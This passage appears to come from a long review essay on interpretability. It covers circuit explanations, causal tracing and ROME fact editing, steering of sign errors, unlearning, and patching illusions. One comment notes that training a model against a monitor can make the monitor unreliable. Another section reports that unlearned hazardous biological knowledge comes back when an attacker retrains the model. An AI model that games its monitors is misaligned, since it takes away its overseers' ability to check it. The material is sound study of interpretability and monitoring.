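A probe's accuracy does not meet the causal-mechanistic condition, and neither does a steering vector unless someone can say how the vector changes the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want each intermediate step of an explanation to match the model's activations at the corresponding layer. Matching only the model's final output isn't enough, because two programs can give the same answers by different methods.

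Even the complete list of a network's operations, which Millière and Buckner dismiss as an explanation, would meet all four conditions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore adds a list of explanatory virtues from the philosophy of science, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. An intervention test can measure some of them:

| Virtue | Meaning | Can an intervention test measure it? |
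|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The explanation makes the observed data probable | Yes, for the interventions tried |
| Precision | It rules out many possible results | Partly, if it predicts exact outputs |
| Fruitfulness | It predicts data that nobody used to create it | Yes, if the inputs or interventions are new |
| Being hard to vary | Small changes would make it worse | Only if researchers also test the changed versions |
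| Unification | It explains many observations together | Only if the tests cover several behaviours |
| Simplicity | It has a short description | No |
| Consistency | It contains no contradictions | No |
| Lawfulness | It appeals to general principles about networks | Not with tests on a single model |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important. They call an explanation $E$ hard to vary if no small change to it increases

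$$\log P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E),$$

where $k(E)$ measures its complexity. This settles a problem that necessity and sufficiency left open in the four-unit network. Adding C to an explanation that already contains A and B makes it more complex without making it more accurate, so C should go.

Practical usefulness is one kind of fruitfulness on this list, so a working recipe is evidence for an explanation but can't replace the other virtues. Circuits do well on accuracy and falsifiability but badly on unification and lawfulness, because researchers usually study one behaviour at a time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi prefer compact proofs, which use an explanation of a model to prove that the model has at least a certain accuracy. A better explanation gives a higher guaranteed minimum or a shorter proof. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models.

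Like Joshi and colleagues, they accept that the precision needed depends on the task, so even on their view no single level of detail makes an explanation complete.

### Local fixes

If researchers get credit only for interventions that work, they have a reason to look for whatever changes the current model most easily. In the four-unit network, setting D to 1 earns as much credit as setting A to 1. But a developer could remove D from the next version without affecting normal behaviour, and the fix would silently stop working. A commenter on Gao's essay adds that understanding might help developers correct the cause of a problem instead of training the model against a monitor, which can make the monitor unreliable.

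Pragmatists can reply that understanding should show up in predictions, which researchers can also score. Someone who knows that the output doesn't normally depend on D can predict that the fix is fragile. Shlegeris suggested testing explanations by whether they help people construct inputs that fool the model, as Gao and colleagues did with long lists. I think this reply is mostly right, but it requires pragmatists to reward correct predictions as well as successful edits. It also can't fully answer Gao's worry about future systems, because nobody can score predictions about models that don't exist yet. The closest substitute is testing on a later version of the same model.

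Another commenter doubts that full understanding is a coherent goal, because no person can hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Answering even one question with certainty would require all that detail, since it means showing that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. If Gao would settle for strong but imperfect arguments, the commenter doesn't see how the ambitious programme differs from the pragmatic one. Even those weaker arguments are difficult in practice because of self-repair. The commenter still supports most of the research and thinks much of it is more likely to apply to future systems, so the disagreement may be more about the stated goal than about what to do next.

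### Many explanations that pass the same tests

The full-mechanism standard also assumes that there is one mechanism to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention two research teams that proposed incompatible but apparently valid mechanisms for the same algorithmic task. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such conflicts systematically. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network is small enough to search exhaustively for circuits.

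They began by running every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they counted the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates that fit the activations. There were about 536 per circuit, or 45,543 altogether.

They then worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR:

- (p OR q) AND NOT (p AND q)
- (p AND NOT q) OR (q AND NOT p)

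They searched for groups of neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values, and accepted only those with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm. As explanations, the algorithms differ on what the network distinguishes before it reaches its answer. In the top one, the intermediate values for two 0s differ from those for two 1s, while in the bottom one, both bracketed terms are 0 in either case.

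The problem was worse in larger networks. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four gates. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody has shown how severe the problem is in language models, which learn far more tasks.

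Part of the trouble is that the circuit test checks only whether a circuit is sufficient. In the four-unit network, any set of units containing A or B passes, which is 12 of the 15 possible sets. If we also require that removing the set stops the refusals, only four sets pass. If we then ban unnecessary units, only the set made up of A and B passes. The XOR network is harder to deal with. All 159 matches had already passed the more demanding swap test, and Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity didn't single out one explanation.

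They consider two responses, the first of which is to accept any explanation that lets people predict or manipulate the network. This is reasonable for a developer with a specific task, but it means giving up on finding the mechanism. Also, explanations that work equally well for the current network may have different implications for a modified one.

The other response is to add criteria. Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and justify any omissions, or else combining several kinds of evidence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly require a match at every layer. They believe that each network has a unique underlying explanation, and argue that a proposed explanation is unlikely to predict activations throughout a network so well unless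 it is approximately true. The XOR results weaken this argument, since thousands of incompatible explanations passed their tests perfectly. But those explanations were allowed to leave out some neurons, so a test that covered every neuron might eliminate many of them.

Requiring the whole mechanism might not eliminate all competing explanations. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. If two explanations of a network make the same predictions for every possible input and intervention, someone who wants to predict or change the network can use either. Where their predictions differ, researchers can run the experiment.

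## Does knowing where a behaviour is computed tell us where to change it?

The location of a behaviour in a model has turned out to be a poor guide to where to intervene, although knowing what happens at that location sometimes helps. Researchers first tested the link between the two on the recall of facts, and later work on mathematics and on agents found the same pattern. If the part that computes a behaviour were also the part to change, the mediation standard and the recipe standard would rarely conflict, because naming the mediators would be half of writing the recipe.

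### Causal tracing and ROME

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to find out where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three runs:

1. Clean. The model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all its activations.
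2. Corrupted. The model reads the same prompt, but the researchers add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", so it usually loses the answer.
3. Corrupted with restoration. The researchers add the same noise, overwrite the activation at one token and layer with its clean value, and let the rest of the model run.

The total effect is the fall in the probability of "Seattle" from the first run to the second. The indirect effect of an activation is the rise from the second run to the third. Over 1,000 facts, the total effect averaged 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. The MLP blocks had their largest effect at that token, up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues inferred that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about a subject when the model reaches the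 end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

They then tested this idea by rewriting facts in a single middle layer, with a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats the MLP's second matrix, $W$, as a memory that turns a key, which identifies the subject, into a value, which holds what the model knows about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

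1. Find the key $k_*$. Run the model on 50 short random texts that end in "Space Needle" and average the MLP's neuron activations at the last token.
2. Find the value $v_*$. Search for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when the MLP outputs it at that token, with a penalty for changing what kind of thing the model takes the Space Needle to be.
3. Change the matrix so that it turns $k_*$ into $v_*$ and disturbs other memories as little as possible:

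$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}.$$

Here $C$ summarises how keys are distributed in ordinary text. Suppose for simplicity that $C$ is the identity matrix and that the Space Needle's key is (1, 0). Then a subject with the key (0, 1) keeps its old value, and one with the key (0.6, 0.8) gets 60% of the change meant for the Space Needle.

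ROME worked well on GPT-2 XL. After an edit, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on all the edited prompts and on 96.4% of paraphrases. On similar subjects that the edit should have left alone, it gave the correct answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did about as well on the edited prompts but reduced the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%.

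The edits also seemed to confirm the tracing results. When Meng and colleagues tried ROME at different layers and tokens, it worked best in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, roughly where tracing had found the largest effects. They took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

### Checking one fact at a time

That comparison used averages over many facts, and averages can match even if tracing a particular fact doesn't help us find where to edit it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, therefore traced 652 individual facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. ROME and its successor MEMIT edit this model within layers 4 to 9. Their edits worked even though many of the facts appeared to be stored elsewhere, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

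For each fact and layer, they calculated how much of the lost probability of the true answer came back when they restored that layer:

$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}}(\text{true}) - p_{\text{noised}}(\text{true})}{p_{\text{clean}}(\text{true}) - p_{\text{noised}}(\text{true})}.$$

They then edited the fact at that layer and calculated how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability the edit achieved:

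$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{false}) - p_{\text{before}}(\text{false})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(\text{false})}.$$

If noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.92 to 0.02 and restoring a layer brings it back to 0.47, the tracing effect is 0.5. If an edit raises "Paris" from 0.2 to 0.6, the rewrite score is also 0.5. (In practice they restored five neighbouring layers at a time.)

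If facts are easiest to change where they are stored, rewrite scores should rise with tracing effects. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in GPT-J, the correlation between them was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also predicted rewrite scores from the choice of layer alone, which gave an $R^2$ of 0.947, and from the tracing effect alone, which gave 0.016. Using both gave 0.948, so the tracing effect added almost nothing to the prediction once the layer was known.

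These figures slightly overstate the case. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But the result also held for paraphrases, side effects on similar subjects, GPT-2 XL, a second dataset, and editing methods whose success varied more.

Perhaps inserting a false fact is simply the wrong task, since it need not involve the place where the model keeps the true one. Hase and colleagues tried four alternatives, illustrated here with the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in":

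| Editing problem | Goal of the edit |
|---|---|
| Error injection (the original task) | Make the model answer "Sweden" |
| Tracing reversal | Make it give the answer it gives when noise hides the subject |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" likely even when noise hides the subject |

Fact forcing has little practical use, but it matches causal tracing most closely, because it uses the same noisy input and has the same goal. It was also the only problem where tracing clearly helped predict editing success, and even there it explained only about 3% of the variation beyond what the choice of layer explained. In the other cases it added at most 1.5%. The choice of layer explained 58.5% on average across all the problems and four editing methods, so this time much of the variation was left for tracing to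 explain.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute, since each layer adds to the same running total. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had made a similar conjecture about the middle layers. Hase and colleagues still find this puzzling, because rearranging a transformer's layers usually badly damages the model.

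They conclude that tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact while it processes a prompt, but not where an edit would best change what the model says. Similarly, unit D in the four-unit network carries no information about the request but can still switch refusals on.

The tracing results can be right even though they don't help with editing. Hase and colleagues credit tracing with showing the importance of MLP activations at the last token of the subject, and ROME works better there than at other tokens, though this is again a comparison of averages. They also warn that a successful edit may be no evidence that the editor has found the right place. That warning applies to many earlier studies, and it is strengthened by edits that work at randomly chosen attention heads.

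### Sign errors in five models

Hase and colleagues changed weights. Steering changes activations directly, so it might work wherever the model makes a decision. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar, November 2026) tested this on mistakes that consist of a single token. In one example, Qwen-2.5-72B was calculating the determinant of a 4-by-4 matrix. It wrote a minus sign where it needed a plus, did everything else correctly, and answered 323 instead of 83.

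The researchers collected 3,253 solutions to determinant and integration-by-parts problems from five models, some correct and some with sign errors. They used 1,000 of these to choose which layers and direction to test. Before scoring the remaining 2,253, they wrote down their predictions for each model and what would count as a pass.

To find where a model chooses between plus and minus, they replayed its solution up to the sign and used the logit lens to compare the two signs' scores after each layer. In 70% to 100% of the errors with a clear decision, depending on the model and task, the written sign's lead over the other sign was largest in the last quarter of the network. Correct signs mostly followed the same pattern.

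They then subtracted a "minus" direction at the late layers that contributed most to the written sign, and counted how often a minus in a wrong solution became a plus. The table combines both batches of solutions, at the strongest of the three standard doses:

| Model | Determinant errors decided in the last quarter | Minus signs flipped, determinants | Minus signs flipped, integration |
|---|---|---|---|
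| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | 39% | 54% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | 28% | 37% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 35% | 81% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 95% | 34% | 76% |
| Phi-4 | 97% | 3% | 4% |

On the held-out solutions, the rate ranged from 4% for Phi-4 to 93% for Llama on integration, though the Llama figure is based on only 14 cases, 13 of them successful. Random directions of the same size flipped 1 sign in 923, so the direction matters. The researchers scored 29 predictions, and 23 passed, including the prediction that steering would almost never work on Phi-4. They based that prediction on the first batch rather than on the location of the decision, which would have suggested the opposite.

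Phi-4's sign is hard to flip for two reasons. Its MLPs write the sign across about 15 layers, and on determinants the two layers that the researchers steered supply only 19% of the MLPs' total push towards it. The wrong sign also has a median lead of 17.8 logits on determinants, compared with roughly 5.5 to 7.5 for Gemma, Llama and Qwen and less than that for Mistral. Steering at the standard dose cuts Phi-4's lead by about 40%, to about 10 logits, so the model still writes a minus. In the first batch, the only two signs that flipped had leads of 3.5 and 3.75.

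Ablating all fifteen layers lowered the average lead on determinants by only 1.34 logits. Other components may have compensated (self-repair), or the ablation may have been too weak, since the researchers replaced each layer's output with its average, which can preserve part of its usual effect. The direction does have a causal effect in Phi-4. At four times the standard strength, steering a single layer flipped 12 of 57 determinant errors, and steering a different layer flipped 29 of 40 integration errors.

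Agarwal and colleagues write that only an intervention can reveal these obstacles, not a map of where the model decides. This seems too pessimistic. The lead is a difference between two output scores, which anyone can read without intervening, and the spread across fifteen layers came from the same attribution method used to choose the two layers to steer. Someone who had looked at both could have guessed that Phi-4 would be difficult to steer. However, the lead doesn't fully predict how well steering works. In a small batch of ten integration errors, Qwen's median lead was 17.3, but steering still flipped 37% of its minus signs on that task.

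They also suggest that the type of mechanism predicts how well steering works. Some layers, which they call stamps, push towards a minus sign regardless of what the model is writing. Others, called amplifiers, strengthen whichever sign is already ahead. They expect stamps to be easier to steer. But Qwen has the clearest stamp and Llama the clearest amplifier, and steering flipped Llama's signs more often on both tasks.

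Even where steering worked, it removed minus signs whether or not they were correct. In Llama's correct determinant solutions, steering at the same strength broke 131 of 138 minus signs and none of the 72 plus signs. A developer who couldn't tell in advance which minus signs were wrong would do more harm than good with it. The researchers had found where the model writes a minus sign, but the direction they steered along carries no information about whether the sign is correct.

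### Knowing what a part does

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) confirm in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that causal tracing is a poor way to choose what to edit. They found that editing the components it identifies often works no better than updating the whole model. But they argue that a better account of the mechanism does help.

On their account, a model recalls a fact in two stages. When it is asked which sport an athlete plays, MLPs in certain layers first look up the sport and add it to the activations for the athlete's name. Later components extract the sport and turn it into an answer. Methods that rank components by their effect on the output tend to select those later components. Editing them can change the answer to one kind of question but leave the sport in the activations, so the model may still retrieve it when the question is worded differently.

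Guo and colleagues therefore edited only the lookup layers. To find these layers, they trained probes to read the athlete's sport from each layer and chose the layers where accuracy rose sharply. For more varied facts, they used patching to find the components that extract the answer, and then the MLPs that supply those components. They fine-tuned these layers in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters so that the models would give false answers. They compared the results with edits to components chosen by causal tracing, to random components and to the whole model.

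When they changed the sports of selected athletes, three results favoured the lookup layers:

- The edits carried over to multiple-choice questions, where the new answer was more than 40 percentage points more common than with any other choice of components.
- After the researchers retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes, the models recovered only about 20% of the facts about the other half. With causal tracing, they recovered up to 63%.
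- Probes found less trace of the original sport. In models edited with causal tracing, the early layers still represented it almost perfectly.

The advantage depended on the task. When the researchers changed the sport of every basketball player to golf, most choices of components worked about equally well. On the more varied facts, the retraining test showed no clear difference between the methods, because none of the edited models relearned much.

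These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, who found that the size of a tracing effect doesn't predict the best layer for editing a particular fact. Guo and colleagues instead chose layers by their function and tested the edits under new conditions. Their results give some support to the full-mechanism standard, because the order of the steps led them to expect that edits to the second stage would fail on new kinds of question.

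Later work on unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge from a trained model, has also found some benefit from localization. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) compares a localized method with one that updates the whole model, on a test of hazardous biological knowledge. In one model, the whole-model method reduced accuracy from 64.8% to 38.9%, but 25 steps of retraining brought it back to 61.0%. After 100 steps, accuracy was 64.5% with the whole-model method and 58.4% with the localized one. The localized method slows an attacker who retrains the model, but most of the knowledge still comes back.

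Nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact, so it is hard to tell whether such methods work because they find the right weights. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built models where they knew the location. They trained language models on the personal details of invented people, and allowed the text about each group of people to change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. Then they applied unlearning methods to remove some of the details.

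Each method's score was the probability that it had changed a weight storing the targeted details more than a weight that didn't store them, so 0.5 is chance. In the smaller model, the strongest existing method scored 0.515, even though it suppressed email addresses almost as well as a method restricted to the correct weights. After further training on other people's details, the restricted method's model leaked the fewest of the removed addresses. For details made up of numbers, the two methods were equally resistant to recovery of what had been removed.

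Knowing the true location can therefore make an edit last longer, but current methods are poor at finding it. Boglioni and colleagues also made their task easier than it would be in practice by confining each group's details to a small set of weights, and they acknowledge that ordinary models may not store memories so neatly. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) shows that, with the data and the unlearning method held fixed, models that separate the unwanted knowledge more cleanly from the rest lose less of what they should keep. If two kinds of knowledge share the same structure, finding it doesn't let us remove one without damaging the other.

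### Training only part of a model

A developer can also use localization to decide which weights to train and which to freeze. *CLUE* (2025) does this for unlearning. It sorts neurons by whether they are needed for the knowledge being removed, the knowledge being kept, or both, and fine-tunes each group differently. It beat other localization methods, but it finds the circuits only once, before training, so it cannot account for changes during training.

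Several of the same researchers later studied that weakness in *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on a new task while trying to preserve its ability to answer science questions. They updated the whole model, the 800 components in the task's circuit, or 800 random components with the same mix of attention and MLP. On arithmetic, training only the circuit worked better than training the whole model, but no better than training random components. The benefit apparently came from training fewer weights rather than from choosing those in the circuit.

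Their explanation is that circuits move during training, especially the parts in attention, so a circuit found beforehand omits components that would have become important. To test this, they fine-tuned the whole model, found the circuit afterwards, and then started again and trained only that circuit. This worked much better, but it isn't practical because it requires the full training run that localization was supposed to replace.

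Facts are a more favourable case for localization because they depend more on MLPs, which change less. When Chen and colleagues removed hazardous biological knowledge, training only the circuit gave a forgetting score of 0.736, compared with 0.716 for random components and 0.685 for the whole model. Training only the circuit preserved the model's other abilities slightly better than training random components, but slightly worse than training the whole model. When they removed induction, the skill of continuing a repeated pattern, the circuit and the random components scored almost the same (0.955 and 0.952). Guo and colleagues may have had more success with localization partly because they edited facts.

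*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, October 2026) made the comparison on an agent's decision whether to act or ask a question. The agent sees three items and a short request, such as "Ship the Sam draft now". It should act if only one item fits and ask if several do. The researchers chose five models that often asked when they didn't need to.

In every model, they found a layer where moving the activation along a single direction made the model act instead of asking. This worked on 72% to 100% of unnecessary questions in new test cases. Random directions never worked at these layers, but the researchers tested them only at a lower strength. At that strength, the chosen direction itself flipped 12% to 20% of decisions in four of the models. Phi-4 was the easiest to change, with all 24 decisions flipped, although it was the hardest to steer in the study of sign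 errors. How well steering works evidently depends on the behaviour as well as the model.

Since steering had already shown that these locations affect the decision, they should have been good places for a permanent fix. Zavattari and colleagues trained two LoRAs (small additions to the weights) on the same corrections, one restricted to layers around the effective location and one covering all layers. To pass, a model had to need far fewer corrections from a simulated supervisor, lose at most 10 of about 100 legitimate questions and keep its general abilities. The table shows how many complete runs passed:

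| Model | Localized training | Training all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Localized training clearly helped on Qwen. Training all its layers removed too many legitimate questions and taught the model to repeat questions the user had already answered, and localized training avoided both problems. But on Gemma, localized training produced a model that never asked anything, even when the request was ambiguous. Mistral-Nemo also stopped asking most of its legitimate questions. OLMo lost between 12 and 15 legitimate questions, just over the limit, and Phi-4 failed mostly because the supervisor's workload didn't fall enough.

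This is a small artificial task, and Phi-4's results varied so much between runs that the exact counts deserve little weight. Even so, the study suggests that a place where a push changes the decision isn't necessarily the best place to train. The researchers had found such a place in all five models, but it was reliably the best place to train in only one.

They also tried to predict which models would benefit. Their first rule used the angle between the direction for asking and a direction for the style of the reply, and their second also used the depth of the effective layer. They wrote down each rule's predictions before testing new models. Both rules failed, and they chose not to fit a third to the same five models.

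An experiment that varied the width of the trained band of layers gives a partial explanation. With only 3 layers trained, Gemma couldn't learn the corrections at all. With 8 to 12, it learned never to ask. With 18 of its 26 layers trained, it learned to ask only when necessary. Training a few layers may be enough to change a decision but not enough to teach the model when to change it. Qwen needed only 8 of its 36 layers, so for now a developer has to find the right width for each model by trial and error.

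## Does a successful intervention show that the explanation is right?

Finding where a model computes a behaviour often doesn't tell us where to edit it, but an edit that works might still tell us where the model computes the behaviour. Much interpretability research relies on this inference, which Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, break into four steps:

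1. Use some heuristic to pick a location that might be responsible for the behaviour.
2. Run the model on a set of inputs and record its activations.
3. Change the activations at that location and let the model produce new outputs.
4. If the outputs change as expected, count this as evidence that the location is responsible.

Unit D in the four-unit network is a simple counterexample. Setting it to 1 produces refusals, which it never normally causes. But D is 0 on every input, so no probe would have picked it. Wang and Veitch studied a more convincing case, where a probe had picked the location and an experiment with random locations seemed to confirm the choice.

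### Truthful answers from random attention heads

They used Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. An existing steering method trains a probe on each head to distinguish truthful answers from false ones, then selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. While the model writes, the method shifts each selected head's activations by a multiple of the average difference between that head's activations on truthful and false answers. This makes the model more truthful, and the method's developers found that steering all the heads worked no better than steering these 16.

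Wang and Veitch applied the same method to 16 random sets of 16 heads. They scored the answers by multiplying a rating for truthfulness by a rating for informativeness, so a model couldn't score well by giving noncommittal answers. Intervening on the probed heads produced much better scores than intervening on the random ones (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

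The method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to compute the steering vectors. If a head's activations barely differ between truthful and false answers, the average difference is mostly noise, so steering may fail because the vector is bad rather than because the head is the wrong place to intervene. A fair comparison between locations needs the best possible edit at each one.

To find it, Wang and Veitch borrowed a training objective called IPO, which developers use to align models with people's preferences. For each question $x$ with a truthful answer $y^+$ and a false answer $y^-$, it pushes

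$$\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}$$

towards a fixed target, where $\pi_0$ gives the original model's probabilities and $\pi$ the edited model's. An edit that doubles the probability of the truthful answer and halves that of the false one scores log 4, or about 1.39. Because the target is finite, training has no reason to keep distorting the model after reaching it.

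The edit changes what a layer adds to the residual stream $r$:

$$r_{\text{edited}} = r_{\text{original}} + (a \cdot o)\sum_{h \in S} W_h b_h.$$

Here $S$ is the chosen set of heads, $W_h$ is the matrix through which head $h$ writes to the residual stream, and $b_h$ is a steering vector for that head. The vector $o$ consists of the outputs of all the layer's heads, so $a \cdot o$ sets the strength of the edit separately for each token. Training optimizes $a$ and $b_h$.

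Without any restriction on the heads, this training gave an almost perfect combination of truthfulness and informativeness, far better than the original steering method. The 16 probed heads alone did about as well as the unrestricted edit, but the random sets of heads were often just as good, so this result is not strong evidence that the probed heads control truthfulness. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 single heads chosen at random. Five matched the unrestricted edit, and none of the five had high probing accuracy.

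If an edit works because the behaviour is located where the edit is made, the best edit there should work better than the best edit elsewhere. A bad edit elsewhere shows only that the experimenter hasn't found a good one. On this comparison, successfully editing the probed heads gives no reason to think that truthfulness is located in them.

The edits are less local than "a single head" suggests. Each one writes through the chosen head, but its strength depends, through the vector $a$, on every head in the layer. All heads also write to the same residual stream, so a trained edit can affect the model through almost any of them. That may be why so many locations work. The experiment therefore tests whether something written at a head could make the model truthful, not whether what the head normally writes does so. The original steering vectors are closer to testing the latter because they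 come from the model's own activations.

The probed heads did have a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the model only compares the probabilities of given answers. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads might matter more for what the model "knows" than for what it writes, though they don't consider this rigorous evidence. They also point out that "localized" can mean very different things. In the weakest sense, it means only that an edit at the location can change the behaviour, which any successful edit proves. A developer who wanted to monitor truthfulness through a few heads would need those heads to be necessary for it. A successful edit doesn't show that they are, because edits at unrelated heads can change truthfulness too.

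### A patch that builds its own pathway

Optimized edits can write values that the model would never produce. Activation patching seems safer, because it copies values from another ordinary run. But patching along a single direction can also create values that occur in neither run, as Makelov and colleagues show. To patch along a unit vector $v$, an experimenter replaces only the part of the activation that lies along $v$:

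$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{target}} + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{target}})\,v.$$

In the four-unit network, the activations are (1, 1, 1, 0) when z = 1 and (0, 0, 0, 0) when z = 0. Patching C or D alone from the first run into the second does nothing. Now patch along (C + D)/√2, which is the vector (0, 0, 1/√2, 1/√2). The source lies 1/√2 along this vector and the target lies 0 along it, so the patched activations are

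$$(0,0,0,0) + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}\left(0,0,\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2},\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\right) = (0,\,0,\,0.5,\,0.5).$$

D is now 0.5, and y rises to 0.5. The patch works because C differs between the runs and D can affect the output, but no single unit does both. An experimenter who saw only the result might conclude that the network represents z along this direction and uses it to decide whether to refuse.

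In Makelov and colleagues' three-unit network, the hidden units are $h = (x, 0, x)$ and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. Patching along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$ gives hidden units of $(3, 2, 1)$ and an output of 5. Replacing $h_3$, the only unit that carries $x$ to the output, would also give an output of 5.

The same thing can happen in a real MLP. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream. So, like C, at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activation space are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues studied sentences that mention Mary and John and end with "John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on information about which name came first, and that later heads use it to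 choose the name. The MLP in layer 8 seemed to contribute very little.

They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a direction carrying this information. DAS uses gradient descent to find the direction that, when patched, best produces the outputs a hypothesis predicts. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. At 100%, the two names are tied on average, and above 100% the model prefers the wrong one.

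| What the experimenters patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three patches have similar effects, as expected if the direction carries the information the model uses. In the MLP, removing the disconnected part eliminates most of the effect, and patching the whole activation slightly helps the model choose correctly. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which suggests that the direction's effect depends little on what the MLP learned.

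This also helps explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers that didn't seem to store them. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit is roughly equivalent to an intervention along one direction. When Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention almost completely stopped working. An edit can legitimately open a new pathway, since its aim is to change the model, but its success doesn't show that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

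### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary along disconnected dimensions as well as connected ones, so a faithful direction will often include some of both. In their view, Makelov and colleagues discovered a fact about the geometry of representations, and nothing is wrong with a method that finds it.

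They also argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test, because it rejects $h_3$, the one direction in the three-unit network that everyone accepts. Patching $h_3$ from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 raises the output from 1 to 5. Patching along just the connected part of this direction, (0, 0.4, 0.2), raises the output to 1.8, which is 20% of that increase.

That figure depends on whether the remaining vector is rescaled. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1 before they patch along it, which makes the output 5, so $h_3$ passes. But the illusory direction then passes too, because in a network with only one output, the connected parts of all directions that affect the output differ only in length. We therefore can't use the three-unit network to judge whether the test works. GPT-2's MLP has 768 outputs, so the test can distinguish between directions there.

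Wu and colleagues make a stronger case about the experiments. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. A percentage fall in the model's preference can look large when little has changed. For example, if the probability of the correct name goes from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference has fallen by about 50%. Makelov and colleagues respond that several components usually share such a job, so one that consistently shifts the preference this much is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone. On average, GPT-2 favours the correct name by odds of about 33 to 1, and a fall of 46.7% would leave roughly 6 to 1. That is a substantial effect, but researchers who required the answer to change would not have mistaken the direction for the real one.

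In their experiments on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair, such as the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may only make the model say "Rome" and would probably fail on other facts.

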